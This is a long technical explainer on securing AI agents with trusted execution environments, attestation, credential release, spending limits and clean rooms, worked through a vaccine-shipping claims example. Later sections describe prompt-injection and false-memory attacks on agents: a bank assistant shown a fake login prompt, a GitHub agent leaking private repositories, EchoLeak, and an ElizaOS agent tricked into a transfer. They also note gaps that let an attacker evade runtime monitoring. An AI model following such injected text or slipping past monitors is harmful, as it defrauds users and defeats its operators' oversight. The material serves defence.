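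One problem is the lack of reproducible builds. Hess and colleagues warned that changing a single instruction in one program could create a backdoor. In the system they first examined, one engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's security staff would probably never have found. Meta has since automated its builds and published more source code, but outsiders still could not rebuild the complete images, so they could not rely on reading the source code alone.

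The other concerns whose chip signs the report. The phone checked that the chip was a genuine AMD processor, but not that it belonged to Meta. Researchers had already extracted signing keys from some AMD chips, and Hess and colleagues note that such keys were freely available online. Anyone with one of these keys can forge reports, so compromised hardware needs a separate plan. Meta now publishes a hash of each chip's certificate in the transparency log. Auditors can work from this list, but the log cannot show that a listed chip is uncompromised or is in Meta's building.

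Two of the eight issues that Meta did not fix matter for machine agents. The first is that the log depends on Cloudflare's honesty. Its entries are not cryptographically linked to earlier ones, so Cloudflare and Meta together could rewrite its history. In October 2026, Meta still described it as a simple log that a third party maintains. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Cloudflare has a contract with Meta but not with WhatsApp's users, who ultimately depend on Cloudflare caring about its reputation.

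The second is a mistake in how Meta hashes folders of private files, such as prompts. The method hashes the files' contents in alphabetical order of their names, but leaves out the names. Suppose the vaccine system did the same with a folder of two files, "clause-v3" with the 30-minute limit and "clause-v4" with the 60-minute limit. An administrator renames the first file "archive" and the second "clause-v3". The contents are still in the same order, so the hash doesn't change, but a program that opens "clause-v3" now reads 60 minutes. Meta replied that its private files contain no code that could run inside the TEE, but that wouldn't protect a contract clause, where the danger is a wrong number. Hashing the names along with the contents would fix the mistake.

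### Changes after start-up

Even a perfect measurement describes the program only as it was when it was loaded. If an attacker later exploits a bug to change the program in memory, the hardware will keep reporting the original measurement. A new nonce doesn't help, because it shows only that the hardware signed the report recently, not that it measured the program again.

The draft framework by Spina and colleagues tries to close this gap with repeated checks in three layers:

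| Layer | What it checks | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Genuine TEE, firmware version, debugging switched off | Pass or fail |
| Image | Operating system, programs and model files match an approved list | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | Core structures of the operating system are unchanged; running programs and outgoing connections match what the operator expects | Pass, alert or fail |

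The runtime checks run every 60 seconds by default. A failure in any layer withdraws trust immediately. If the reports stop, trust should lapse after two intervals, so an attacker gains little by blocking them. An alert does not withdraw trust, so operators can learn what normal behaviour looks like before they enforce anything.

The program that evaluates the evidence runs inside the TEE or right beside it, and only its signed verdict leaves. This keeps private details inside and avoids exporting gigabytes of memory every minute. But an attacker who has taken over the operating system may be able to change the verdict if the program depends on that system. The framework allows the program to run at a higher privilege level than the operating system, which seems well worth the extra work for high-consequence actions.

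Spina and colleagues acknowledge that the basic checks miss some ways of redirecting the operating system's functions, and that behavioural monitoring misses both an attacker who stays within the expected pattern and data hidden inside permitted connections. Prompt injection could lead an agent to a wrong decision without making it start an unusual program or contact an unusual address, and the agent would pass all three layers.

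The interval between checks is another limit. An attacker who compromises an agent just after one check has almost a minute before the next, which is more than enough time to send a payment order. The framework also provides for checks on demand, so a bank could request one immediately before a large payment. The vaccine agent can more simply start a new virtual machine for each claim and shut it down afterwards, which leaves an attacker only a few minutes to change anything.

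### What to measure for an agent

An agent's model, instructions, tools and policy can all change while its code stays the same, so they need measuring too.

| Part of the vaccine agent | What to measure | What someone could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Program and libraries | The complete system image | Alter the function that counts warm minutes |
| Model weights | The model file | Load a model trained to favour the shipper |
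| System prompt and filters | Each file, as the program loads it | Add an instruction to disregard short alarms |
| Tools | Their definitions and the addresses they may contact | Point the file-reading tool at another database |
| Policy | The text of clause 7.2, with its name and dates | Exchange version 3 for version 4 |
| Settings | Each value, or a check against a fixed list | Switch on a test mode that skips a check |

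A large model's weights can exceed 100 gigabytes, and hashing them all at start-up causes a long delay. Spina and colleagues suggest storing the weights under authenticated encryption, which makes decryption fail if anyone has altered the file. The TEE has to decrypt the weights anyway, so the check adds little work. But an older model encrypted with the same key would also decrypt correctly, so the verifier still needs a recorded hash that identifies the version. The framework recommends keeping this hash as evidence.

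The framework also recommends keeping system prompts and filter rules in separate files, so that each gets its own hash. If they are embedded in the program's code, the verifier can tell that the program has changed but not which part. Agents written in Python or similar languages need particular care, because after start-up they can fetch and run new code that the measurement did not cover.

No agreed format exists yet for reporting all this. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes adding claims to the RFC 9711 token, including hashes of the model and of the policy on permitted inputs, a list of the addresses the agent may call, and a reference to a list of its software components. A platform with several agents can nest a token for each agent and each model. The proposal leaves prompts and the tools themselves for later, although changing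 either can affect what an agent does as much as changing the model.

This is an individual Internet-Draft from an author at Huawei, not a standard. Anyone may submit such a draft, and the IETF asks readers to cite it only as work in progress. The February 2026 version expired in August.

A TEE can confirm some claims about an agent more fully than others. Software inside the TEE can hash a model file, so the hardware can support a claim about that file. The TEE cannot observe how the model was trained months earlier, so a claim about the training data is only as trustworthy as whoever signs it. A list of permitted addresses does not block calls to other addresses, so something outside the agent has to enforce the list.

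### A checklist of negative tests

A negative test presents the verifier with a bad system and confirms that the verifier refuses it. Trail of Bits judged that negative tests could have caught many of the WhatsApp faults. But Jin and colleagues' three tampering tests, described earlier, would have missed all four of the main ones, because none of those faults required anyone to alter measured code or a signed report.

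Each test should start from a system that passes and change only one thing, because otherwise the refusal may have a different cause. The operator should repeat all the tests after every update to the firmware, the image or the verifier.

| Change to make | Required result |
|---|---|
| Send yesterday's valid report in answer to a new nonce | The verifier rejects it |
| Present a genuine report over a connection with a different key | The verifier closes the connection |
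| Change one byte of the program | The measurement no longer matches, and the verifier refuses |
| Report a higher patch level than the chip's certificate shows | The verifier rejects the report |
| Use firmware below the minimum version, or switch on debugging | The verifier rejects the report |
| Use a genuine chip that is not on the approved list | The verifier rejects the report |
| Add an unknown setting to a file that the host supplies | The TEE ignores the setting or stops |
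| Alter a hardware table or attach an extra network interface | The TEE refuses the change, or the measurement no longer matches |
| Replace the GPU's attestation with an invalid one | The TEE shuts down before it loads any data |
| Offer an expired or revoked image, or one from a test log | The verifier rejects it |
| Rename the prompt or clause files but keep their contents | The hash changes, and the TEE refuses to load them |
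| Make one of the start-up checks fail | The agent does not start |
| Start an unapproved program after a successful attestation | The next runtime check fails, and the relying party withdraws trust |
| Block the runtime reports | Trust lapses after two intervals |
| Disconnect the verifier | The relying party sends no data and accepts no action |

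## Releasing credentials only to attested code

Suppose the carrier and the shipper want to settle accepted claims immediately. The agent needs to be able to order a payment of up to €400,000 from the carrier's account while running on a server that the shipper rents. The carrier can put the payment credential in a key service, which stores secrets and releases them under set rules, because leaving a password on that server would be unsafe. The service releases the credential only to a TEE that attests that it is running the approved program.

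### How attested key release works

1. The carrier stores the credential *s* in the key service, with a rule that lists the permitted measurements *M*.
2. The program in the TEE creates a new pair of keys and obtains an attestation that contains its measurement *m* and the public key *pk*.
3. The program sends the attestation to the key service, which acts as the verifier and checks it as the previous section described.
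4. If the attestation is valid and *m* ∈ *M*, the service encrypts *s* with *pk* and returns the result. Otherwise it returns nothing.
5. The program decrypts *s* with the private key, which has never left the TEE.

The shipper's server carries all these messages but only ever handles the credential in encrypted form.

Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS) can release a credential only to an approved Nitro Enclave. The customer stores the credential encrypted under a master key that KMS keeps, and the enclave sends its attestation with its decryption request. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* explains that the customer can add a condition containing the hash of the approved enclave image. KMS then rejects any request with a different hash or without a valid attestation. When it accepts an attested request, KMS leaves the usual field for the decrypted text empty and returns a version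 that only the enclave can decrypt. It also records the hash in the customer's audit log, so the customer can later see which image obtained the credential.

Small mistakes in the rule can remove this protection. Prowler, a tool that scans cloud accounts for security faults, gives a high severity rating to any rule that permits decryption without an attestation condition, because a compromised host could then use the key directly. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* notes that an enclave in debug mode reports zeros for its code measurements but true values for the host's role and identity number. A rule that checks only those two values would release the credential to a debug enclave. Anyone who can edit the rule can add another measurement, so the carrier should own the key and give the shipper no right to change the key's policy.

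The open-source project Confidential Containers, which runs containers (packaged programs) inside confidential virtual machines, has a key broker that the carrier could run itself. Slides by Ortiz divide the exchange into three requests: the TEE requests a nonce, then sends its evidence with a fresh public key and receives a signed token, and finally exchanges the token for the encrypted secret. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, such a broker releases the keys that decrypt AI models.

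But one attestation may cover several programs. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system that treats a whole machine as one TEE. Containers start after the hardware has taken its measurement, so two containers on that machine have the same attestation. If the company's broker checked only the measurement, either container could fetch the other's secrets. The broker therefore also checks that the container has the right image and was started with the right arguments. The vaccine agent avoids the problem because it has a virtual machine to itself.

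### Exact measurements and publishers' signatures

A release rule can list exact code measurements or accept any program from a given publisher. Intel SGX supports both. Its attestations include two identities for each enclave, a hash of its exact code and an identifier for its developer, according to *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026).

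If the rule accepts only one exact build, the agent can't obtain its credential after any update, even a one-line security fix, until someone changes the rule. A rule that accepts any build signed by the publisher still works after updates, but it also admits every build the developer has ever signed, including last year's version with a known flaw and a test build that skips a check. A minimum version number would exclude the old builds but not a bad new one.

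The same choice arises when an enclave "seals" a secret, which means encrypting it for storage on disk so that the enclave can read it after a restart. If the enclave seals the secret to its exact code, the next version can't read it, but if it uses the developer's identity instead, every enclave from that developer on the same machine can read it.

The exact rule is worth the extra work for high-consequence actions because someone must check each new build before it can spend money. AWS describes how Turnkey, which manages keys for cryptocurrency wallets, does this. Several operators each hold a share of a master key. For each new release, every operator builds the software independently and compares its measurement with the one in the enclave's attestation before sending a share. The enclave cannot start the application until enough shares arrive. For the vaccine agent, the carrier and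 the shipper could both approve each new measurement and remove the old one at the same time.

### What the agent itself should hold

The easiest option is to give the agent a long-lived key, since almost every service accepts one. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that in 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools already installed there to help with the search. It also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth, the usual standard for granting limited access. A TEE makes it harder to copy a key from memory, but if the key is in the language model's prompt, an injected instruction could still get the model to reveal it.

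A thief can use a stolen short-lived token only until it expires. The issuer can also bind the token to a private key, so that each use needs a fresh signature over the request and a stolen copy is useless by itself. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) recommends "zero standing privilege", under which an agent gets access at the start of a task and loses it at the end.

The agent can also work without a payment credential by requesting signatures from a separate component. In an architecture that MetaMask describes, the agent holds only a key that identifies it when it requests a signature. The key that controls the money stays in a TEE with the spending rules. As a further safeguard, Ganesan proposes having the software that launches the agent, not the language model, specify to the signing component which service the agent is connected to. A misled model then can't obtain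 a signature that works at an attacker's site. Ganesan has not yet built the full system.

| What the agent holds | Main advantage | What someone who controls the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| A long-lived key | Works with almost any service | Copy it and use it elsewhere until the owner replaces it |
| A short-lived token | Expires without anyone having to act | Use it for anything it permits until it expires |
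| Only a key for making requests | The payment key stays out of reach | Request any signature that the rules allow |

A separate signer is the best choice for large payments, but it has to be running whenever the agent needs to pay.

### Two signing services

Coinbase's wallet service keeps the keys and the program that applies the spending rules in one enclave. The customer's software signs each request with a key called the Wallet Secret. The enclave verifies this signature itself, so Coinbase staff who control the surrounding servers can't forge a request. According to AWS, a separate data key encrypts each wallet's private key, and KMS decrypts those data keys only for the approved enclave image. The enclave's only outside connection is to KMS. Signing typically takes less than 200 milliseconds.

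A sample rule from Coinbase combines a maximum amount with a condition on the destination address, which is close to what the vaccine payment needs. If no rule matches a request, Coinbase rejects it. Customers need a separate permission to change the rules through the API, and they can pause a policy without deleting it. The agent's API key should not allow it to change the rules or pause the policy.

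Because a Nitro enclave has no permanent storage, the rules have to be kept in a database outside it. Turnkey (2025) assumes that the database's administrator may be dishonest. One enclave applies the rules and signs its decision, and another holds the wallet keys and signs a transaction only if it receives a valid decision. A third enclave signs the customer's data, including the rules and the list of users. This prevents tampering, but an administrator could still let a revoked user back in by restoring last month's data, which has a genuine signature. To limit this, the third enclave signs the data again at regular intervals, and the others reject any signature older than a set age. An administrator could still restore data signed just before a revocation, but only until the signature reaches that age.

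Turnkey's customers can set rules, such as requiring both a trading bot and a person to approve each transaction. However, no rule applies to a request approved by enough "root" users, and a new account has one root user, who can approve anything alone. If a developer gives that user's key to an agent for a quick test, none of these rules limit the agent. Turnkey makes the customer responsible for setting this up correctly.

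### Workload identity

Companies that run thousands of programs can't give each one a password by hand. SPIFFE, an open standard, lets them issue each running program a short-lived certificate containing its name. As Otsuka and colleagues explain, its accompanying software, SPIRE, runs a small helper on every machine. Before issuing a certificate, SPIRE checks properties of the program, such as the user account it runs under or the hash of its container image, against an entry registered for that name. The payments company Block uses this system in production.

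The registered entry determines what such a certificate proves. If the entry for "claims-agent" lists only a user account, any code run under that account gets the same certificate. Even an entry with an image hash may not cover the language model, because the program could load the model after it starts. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as authenticating the container of an identity but not its content, by which they mean the model's weights, its system prompt and the intent behind its next action.

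The carrier could still use SPIFFE to tell the claims agent's connections from those of other services. Before releasing the payment credential, though, it needs an attestation that covers the program, the model and the prompt.

### Delegating and revoking access

An agent may pass part of its work to another agent. The vaccine agent might ask a second agent to translate a delivery note, and the second agent would need access to the note but not to the payment credential. Under the usual principle, each handover can narrow the permissions but never widen them. In Ganesan's design, a person signs a mandate that lists the services an agent may use and the actions it may take, and sets an expiry date. Any mandate the agent passes on must satisfy *P*′ ⊆ *P* and *t*′ ≤ *t*, where *P* and *t* are the original permissions and expiry, and *P*′ and *t*′ are the new ones.

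This condition does not prevent an agent from delegating the same budget more than once. An agent that may pay €400,000 could give two other agents a mandate for €400,000 each. Each mandate would be within the original permissions, but together they would allow €800,000. Long chains of mandates are also hard to check. Otsuka and colleagues found no widely deployed format for recording such a chain, and services have no common vocabulary for comparing permissions from one step to the next. The carrier can avoid both problems by forbidding delegation of the payment credential.

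Revocation is harder once a secret has left the key service. Removing a measurement from the release rule stops future releases, but a program that already has the credential keeps it, so the carrier also has to cancel the credential at the bank. A short-lived token remains usable until it expires, unless the bank checks a revocation list. With a separate signer, the carrier can block the next signature in one place. Ganesan also proposes revoking credentials automatically when a new attestation fails. Whatever the method, the operator should periodically revoke a test credential and measure the time until the first refusal.

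### Several copies spending one limit

Operators often run several copies of an enclave to handle more requests, and an attacker who controls the host can start extra ones. SGX can't distinguish two copies of the same enclave on one machine. If one copy receives a secret and seals it to disk, the others can read it. Briongos and colleagues examined 72 designs that use SGX and found that 14 were vulnerable to this kind of cloning.

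Three of those 14 already used monotonic counters, which can only go up. An enclave stores the counter's current value with its data, and after a restart it rejects data with an older value. This prevents rollback, but two copies that start from the same current data will both pass the check. If each copy keeps its own record of what it has spent, *k* copies with a limit of *L* each can spend up to *kL* in total.

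One solution is to limit how many copies of an enclave can run at once. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) presents Keyfort, a design for small connected devices that lets an enclave set this limit. Briongos and colleagues argue that a complete defence requires a trusted third party to keep track of the copies, and that such a party is usually hard to find. For bank payments, the bank is already such a party because it sees every order.

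A shared limit can also fail without any attacker. Privy's *Stateful policies*, which describes spending limits for cryptocurrency wallets, warns that the service updates the running total only after it signs a transaction. Under a daily cap of 100, two requests for 60 that arrive together can both pass, since each check finds a total of zero. Privy describes these limits as "disaster prevention" and advises customers to combine them with lower limits per transaction. Privy also counts an amount as zero if its software can't read it, so a transaction in an unexpected format can pass without counting toward the limit. Another provider, Silence Laboratories, does not support daily limits because its policy engine keeps no history.

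To enforce a strict spending limit, one component has to handle requests one at a time and reserve each amount before anyone signs the payment. If the payment then fails, the reservation temporarily leaves the agent with less to spend than the limit allows, which is safer than letting it overspend.

### A credential for one payment

For the vaccine claim, the carrier could issue a credential, valid for a week, for one payment of at most €400,000 to the shipper's account. A signing component in its own TEE would hold the credential. Every payment order would include the claim number, and the bank would refuse a second payment with the same number. The "one use" limit would then apply even if someone cloned the signing component or restored its old data.

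A thief who obtained the credential couldn't send the money to another account or pay twice, but could pay the shipper before anyone had decided the claim, or send one euro and use up the only permitted payment. The credential has to contain the shipper's account number, because if it contained only the company's name and the signer looked up the number in a separate record, a thief could redirect the full amount by altering that record.

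These limits give the carrier much less protection against the shipper's own administrator, who wants the money to go to the permitted account. The cap doesn't help, because it equals the whole amount in dispute.

A misled agent can do the same damage. Suppose the truck had collected the load on 1 October, so version 4 applied and the carrier owed nothing for 42 warm minutes. A forged delivery note dated 29 September could lead the agent to apply version 3 and request the payment. The agent would have the approved measurement and a fresh attestation, and the payment would go to the right payee, fall within the cap and not be a duplicate. The carrier would still lose €400,000 that it did not owe. A forged note could also lead the agent to reject a valid claim, and no spending limit can prevent that.

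Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that has been tricked into misusing its own permissions. Ganesan describes a real case from 2025, in which an attacker posted a malicious report in a public GitHub repository. An agent read the report, followed its instructions and published the contents of its user's private repositories. The agent used its own valid token, which gave access to every repository the user could reach. A token for one repository would have kept the others private, but the agent could still have misused its access to that one. Similarly, AWS promises only that, with Turnkey, even a fully compromised agent cannot move funds outside the "policy envelope", which in the vaccine case would still allow a wrongful payment of €400,000.

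## Controlling which data the agent may read and release

The forged delivery note got past every check on the program and the payment because nobody had checked the note itself. An operator also has to decide which data may enter the protected environment and which may leave it. The main danger in the vaccine case, which needs little secrecy, is bad data coming in, while companies that pool confidential records worry more about what gets out.

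### Data rooms and clean rooms

In a company sale, a "data room" is usually a website where the seller uploads contracts and accounts for bidders to read. The site can block downloads and log who opened which file. But if the sale falls through, the bidders' staff still know what they read.

A secure data room, as the term is used here, is more often called a clean room. Each party contributes encrypted records and releases its keys only after a successful attestation. An agreed program then analyses the combined records inside a TEE, and only approved results leave.

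Many products called clean rooms offer much less protection. In a 2024 post, staff at the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, warned that these services often give both parties full access to the data by default. Any protection comes from limits the companies set up themselves.

### One clean room from entry to exit

Suppose three carriers want to know how often refrigerated loads warm up on each route, without showing each other their records. Microsoft's *Azure Clean Room Samples* sets out a sequence they could follow:

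1. Each carrier encrypts its records with a data key and encrypts the data key with a second key. It puts the second key in a key vault that releases it only to the agreed clean room.
2. All the carriers accept a contract that names the program and the datasets, and a security policy for the clean room that will run it.
3. The clean room starts, checks that the carriers still consent, obtains the keys by attestation and decrypts the records inside the TEE.
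4. The program runs, and the clean room encrypts the result so that only the agreed recipient can read it.

In the samples, the storage service currently does the encryption in step 1, so it receives the records unencrypted. Microsoft recommends encrypting them before upload, and a carrier that distrusts the cloud operator should require this.

Microsoft's *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms* describes a service in which database queries can read only the columns listed as permitted for each dataset. A carrier could list the route, the date and the warm minutes, and leave out its customers' names. Every company whose data a query uses has to approve the query before it runs. A query can also set a minimum number of rows for each input and a minimum size for each group in the output. The service rejects the query if an input has too few rows, and drops any output group that is too small. A route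 with only two loads would then disappear from the results. The query's author chooses whether to set these minimums, so the other companies need to check them before they approve the query.

The service is in limited preview. Microsoft lists pooling hospitals' patient records as one possible use, but tells preview customers not to process personal data with the service or run it in production.

These rules suit a fixed list of queries. If a language model wrote its own queries, every party would have to approve each one, so letting the agent choose from a list the parties have already approved is more practical. The parties should be careful with any query that has a blank for the agent to fill in, such as a name or a date, because approving it means approving every query the agent can make from it.

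### How permitted queries add up

A minimum group size doesn't stop anyone from combining two answers. AWS's *Considerations and limitations*, which covers Amazon's clean rooms, gives an example of this, called a differencing attack. One query asks for the total salaries in the sales department and returns 1,000,000. Another asks for the same total without Jane and returns 950,000. Jane therefore earns 50,000, although both queries covered a large enough group. According to *Diffix-Birch* (2018), minimum group sizes date from the 1960s, and by 1979 researchers knew that an analyst with no prior knowledge of a database could get around them.

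The usual remedy is to add random noise to the answers. Differential privacy defines how much noise is enough. Take any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record. A method *M* of answering queries is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible answers,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

When ε is small, the answers look almost the same whether or not Jane is in the data.

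An analyst who can repeat a query and get fresh noise each time can average the noise away. The average of *n* answers has 1/√*n* the error of a single answer, so a hundred repetitions remove nine-tenths of the error. Under the definition, privacy loss accumulates across queries, up to *k*ε for *k* queries at ε each. The operator therefore sets a total budget and refuses further queries once the analyst has used it up. AWS shows its customers an estimate of how many queries they have left.

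Blocking only the suspicious combinations of queries is difficult. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) points out that an attacker can scatter the harmful queries among innocent ones. Detecting them is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A cap on the number of queries is easier to enforce, though it restricts honest analysts too. AWS (2025) introduced such caps for its clean rooms. A cap can cover the whole life of a dataset or reset daily, weekly or monthly.

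An agent can send thousands of queries in a day, so a lifetime cap is safer than one that refills. As with a spending limit, one component should keep the count for all copies of the agent. AWS's minimum group sizes don't currently work with differential privacy, so its customers have to choose between the two protections.

### Showing a secret to a buyer who may not buy

Inventors can struggle to sell a secret invention because buyers won't pay without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes having two AI agents negotiate inside a TEE. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, which has a fixed budget. If they agree on a price, the invention and the money change hands. If they don't, the TEE deletes everything.

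The argument is a short piece of game theory. Let ω be the invention's value with the buyer's investment, and α₀ω what the seller could earn from it alone. Without protection, the buyer can take whatever the seller discloses. The seller therefore discloses nothing and earns α₀ω, while the buyer gets nothing. Inside the TEE the buyer can't take the invention without paying, so the agents split the gain from the deal equally. The price is

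*P* = α₀ω + ½(1 − α₀)ω = ½(1 + α₀)ω.

For an invention worth €1 million, from which the seller alone would earn €400,000, the price is €700,000 and the buyer keeps €300,000. Both are better off than without the TEE.

This all assumes that the TEE keeps the secret. If the secret leaks, the buyer or a thief gets the invention for free, and the seller would have done better not to disclose it. Stephenson and colleagues accept that TEEs sometimes fail, so they split the secret among TEEs from several providers, and a minimum number of providers would have to collude to recover it. In their model, the secret is safe as long as the colluders expect to lose at least as much in penalties as they gain. If the gain from stealing the whole invention would exceed the penalties, the seller should reveal only part of it. The model fits a cloud company, which has assets and a reputation to lose, much better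 than it fits an anonymous thief.

The buyer's agent also has to value the invention sensibly. Random errors do limited harm, because the budget caps overpayment and the seller's agent refuses low offers. In one example, inventions are worth between 0 and 1 and the seller receives 60% of the value. The buyer gains on average as long as the errors stay below 0.4 without a budget cap, or 0.6 with one. In this model, payment errors average out to zero. But the seller supplies the material that the buyer's agent reads, and could write it so that every error favours the seller, in which case only the budget would limit the buyer's loss.

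A failed negotiation can also reveal information about the invention. Stephenson and colleagues object to cryptographic proofs that disclose only selected properties of an invention, partly because learning that something is possible can help a rival. Their own scheme has a milder version of this problem. A buyer could tell its agent to refuse unless the invention uses a certain method, learn one fact from the outcome, and return with new instructions. The seller therefore needs to limit the number of sessions, much as a database owner limits queries.

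Some evidence also suggests that current agents wouldn't do what is required of them. A language model can't detect where it is running and has to rely on the text it receives. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models act as the seller's agent. One of the ten, Claude Opus 4.6, scored how much each model disclosed on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
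|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.30 |
| It is in a TEE, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is in a TEE, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models became more guarded after a failed attestation. After a successful one, seven disclosed more and three disclosed less, with GPT-4o's score falling by about 70%. The experiment used simulated attestations outside any TEE, and a low score might reflect a model's bargaining style more than its distrust. Still, an unsupported claim raised disclosure far more than adding the attestation did. Ordinary code, not the model, should therefore verify the environment and release the secret only if the check succeeds.

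### Proving where outside data came from

Much of what an agent reads comes from websites and databases outside the TEE. An encrypted web connection lets the agent verify that a page came from the named server and that nobody altered it on the way. But the agent can't prove this to the carrier, because the server doesn't sign the page. After the opening exchange, both ends of the connection use shared secret keys, so whoever controls the agent's end could have forged the page.

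Town Crier, a system that Fan Zhang and colleagues presented in 2016, puts that end of the connection inside an SGX enclave. The measured program opens the connection, extracts the required item and signs it with a key that an attestation ties to the program. The host relays the encrypted traffic but never has the keys. Zhang and colleagues built the system to supply web data to smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold and pay out money. A flight insurance contract, for example, could pay automatically when an airline's data showed a delay.

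Other systems, such as TLSNotary and DECO, don't need a TEE. A second party holds part of the secret keys for the client's end of the connection, so the client can't forge a page alone. The client has to commit to the data it received before it learns the second party's part of the keys. It can then prove a selected fact from the page and keep the rest private. This works only if the client and the second party don't collude, so it is safest for the relying party to be the second party.

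The vaccine agent could use either method to fetch the collection date from the carrier's booking site. The proof would show that the carrier's server sent a page with 29 September on it, but not that the truck came that day, because the carrier runs the server and could have changed the entry beforehand. The warehouse's gate records would be better evidence, since the warehouse has less at stake. The proof should also cover the exact page and field, because many genuine websites display text that strangers wrote.

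### Genuine data with instructions inside

In a 2026 case study, Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, describes a test of a European bank's assistant, which answers customers' questions about their accounts. The testers sent a customer two cents with a crafted text in the description field. When the customer asked for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a fake request to log in again. Such a message is convincing because it appears in the bank's own app and can mention real transactions. The bank had filters, but the text looked much like an ordinary payment description when a filter examined it alone. The bank has since fixed the problem, and Blue41 confirmed the fixes worked.

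The transfer was real, and the bank's records were accurate. An attested and sealed path to the agent would have delivered the attacker's text intact. *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026), a set of slides for an industry conference, the Confidential Computing Summit, wrongly presents the attack as impossible with such a path. An appendix to the slides says that attestation doesn't stop prompt injection and recommends fixed rules on what the agent may do.

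A planted instruction can also stay in an agent's memory until someone else triggers it. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency. ElizaOS kept conversations from all users and platforms in one shared memory. The researchers sent an agent a Discord message that included an invented record of earlier conversation. The agent replied only to the harmless question at the end, but it stored the whole message. When another user asked it on X to make a transfer, it sent the test currency to the researchers' address.

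Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark of more than 500 attacks and ran it on four models from 2024 and early 2025, all instructed to treat marked text as data. Ordinary prompt injection almost never worked on the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories succeeded 55% of the time. The researchers suggest that models give their own history more weight than text from outside. Extra training helped more than warnings did. Training a small open-weight model on examples of such attacks cut their success rate on simple tasks from 85% to under 2%. Newer models may resist the attacks better without this training, but the attacks have probably improved too.

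A signature on the memory would stop an administrator from editing it directly, another attack that Patlan and colleagues carried out successfully. It wouldn't have stopped the Discord attack, because the agent stored that message itself, so the false memory would have had a valid signature.

### Reducing the risk

Blue41 recommends leaving out any field the task doesn't need, treating everything the agent retrieves as untrusted, restricting what it can send or do, and watching for unusual behaviour. Several of these measures are easy to apply to a narrow task like the vaccine claim.

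| Defence | For the vaccine agent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schema | Accept each reading only as a time and a number, and the collection date only as a date | False numbers and dates |
| Fewer fields | Drop the remarks on the delivery note | Cases where the remarks matter |
| Data kept apart from instructions | Mark outside text as data, and let the model that reads it only fill in a form | Text that misleads without looking like an instruction |
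| Allow-list of sources | Accept data only from the truck's recorder and the warehouse's gate system | Text that outsiders write into a permitted source |
| Empty memory | Start every claim without any stored conversations | Instructions in the current file |
| Fixed output | Allow only "pay", "do not pay" or "refer to a person", with the minutes and the clause version | A wrong choice among the three |

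The fixed schema is the strongest of these, because a field that accepts only a number cannot hold a sentence. But it would have ruined the bank's assistant by removing the payment descriptions that customers want to see. Allow-lists would not have helped either, because the attacker's text arrived through the bank's own transaction database.

Limits on outputs help even when an injection succeeds. Forough and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out private data without the user clicking anything. An agent that can send only a fixed form to two known addresses has far fewer ways to leak a file. It could still encode a little information in its choice of answer or the timing. That is a concern if the agent handles an inventor's secret, but hardly matters if it handles a temperature record.

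The vaccine claim needs a language model only for documents that don't fit the schema. Ordinary code can count the minutes above 8 °C and compare them with the limit. The forged delivery note would still pass the schema check, because 29 September is a valid date. The program should therefore compare the note with the warehouse's gate record and refer the claim to a person if the two don't match.

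## Fixing which clause or policy version applies

Once the program has a reliable collection date, it still has to find the text of clause 7.2 that applies to that date. A file called "clause-7.2" contains whatever an administrator last saved under that name. The latest version is genuine but may be wrong for this load. Amendments often apply only to new cases, so the old and new versions can both be in force for a while.

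### Giving a text one fixed identity

The parties can identify a text by its hash instead of its name. But a hash depends on a file's exact bytes, which can differ between two copies of the same clause. For example, two programs may end lines differently or put different kinds of space between "30" and "minutes". The copies look identical on a screen but have different hashes, so the agent would reject a genuine clause.

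The parties therefore convert the text to a canonical form, one agreed way of writing it as bytes, before they hash it. They have to fix the character encoding, the line endings and the order of any labelled fields. *Operational permit-receipt gate (ORPRG)*, a 2026 patent filing, describes software that also converts each of an agent's requests to a canonical form and hashes it. The software lets a request through only with a permit that contains a hash of the policy and a number for the policy's period. The filing gives no evidence of how well this design works.

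The conversion before hashing should remove only differences that cannot change the meaning. If it dropped punctuation, "1.5 hours" and "15 hours" would have the same hash. If it dropped formatting, words that a lawyer had struck through would appear to be part of the clause again.

The hash also has to cover anything else the clause depends on. If clause 1.4 defines where in the truck the sensor must be, someone could change the outcome of a claim by amending clause 1.4 without changing the hash of clause 7.2.

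### The version record

A hash doesn't show when a text applies, so the parties put it in a version record and both sign that. The records for the vaccine contract could look like this:

| Field | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Hash of the 30-minute clause and its definitions | Hash of the 60-minute clause and its definitions |
| Parties | The shipper and the carrier | The shipper and the carrier |
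| Start | Loads collected on or after 1 January | Loads collected on or after 1 October |
| Cases covered | Refrigerated medicines | Refrigerated medicines |
| Predecessor | Hash of version 2's record | Hash of version 3's record |

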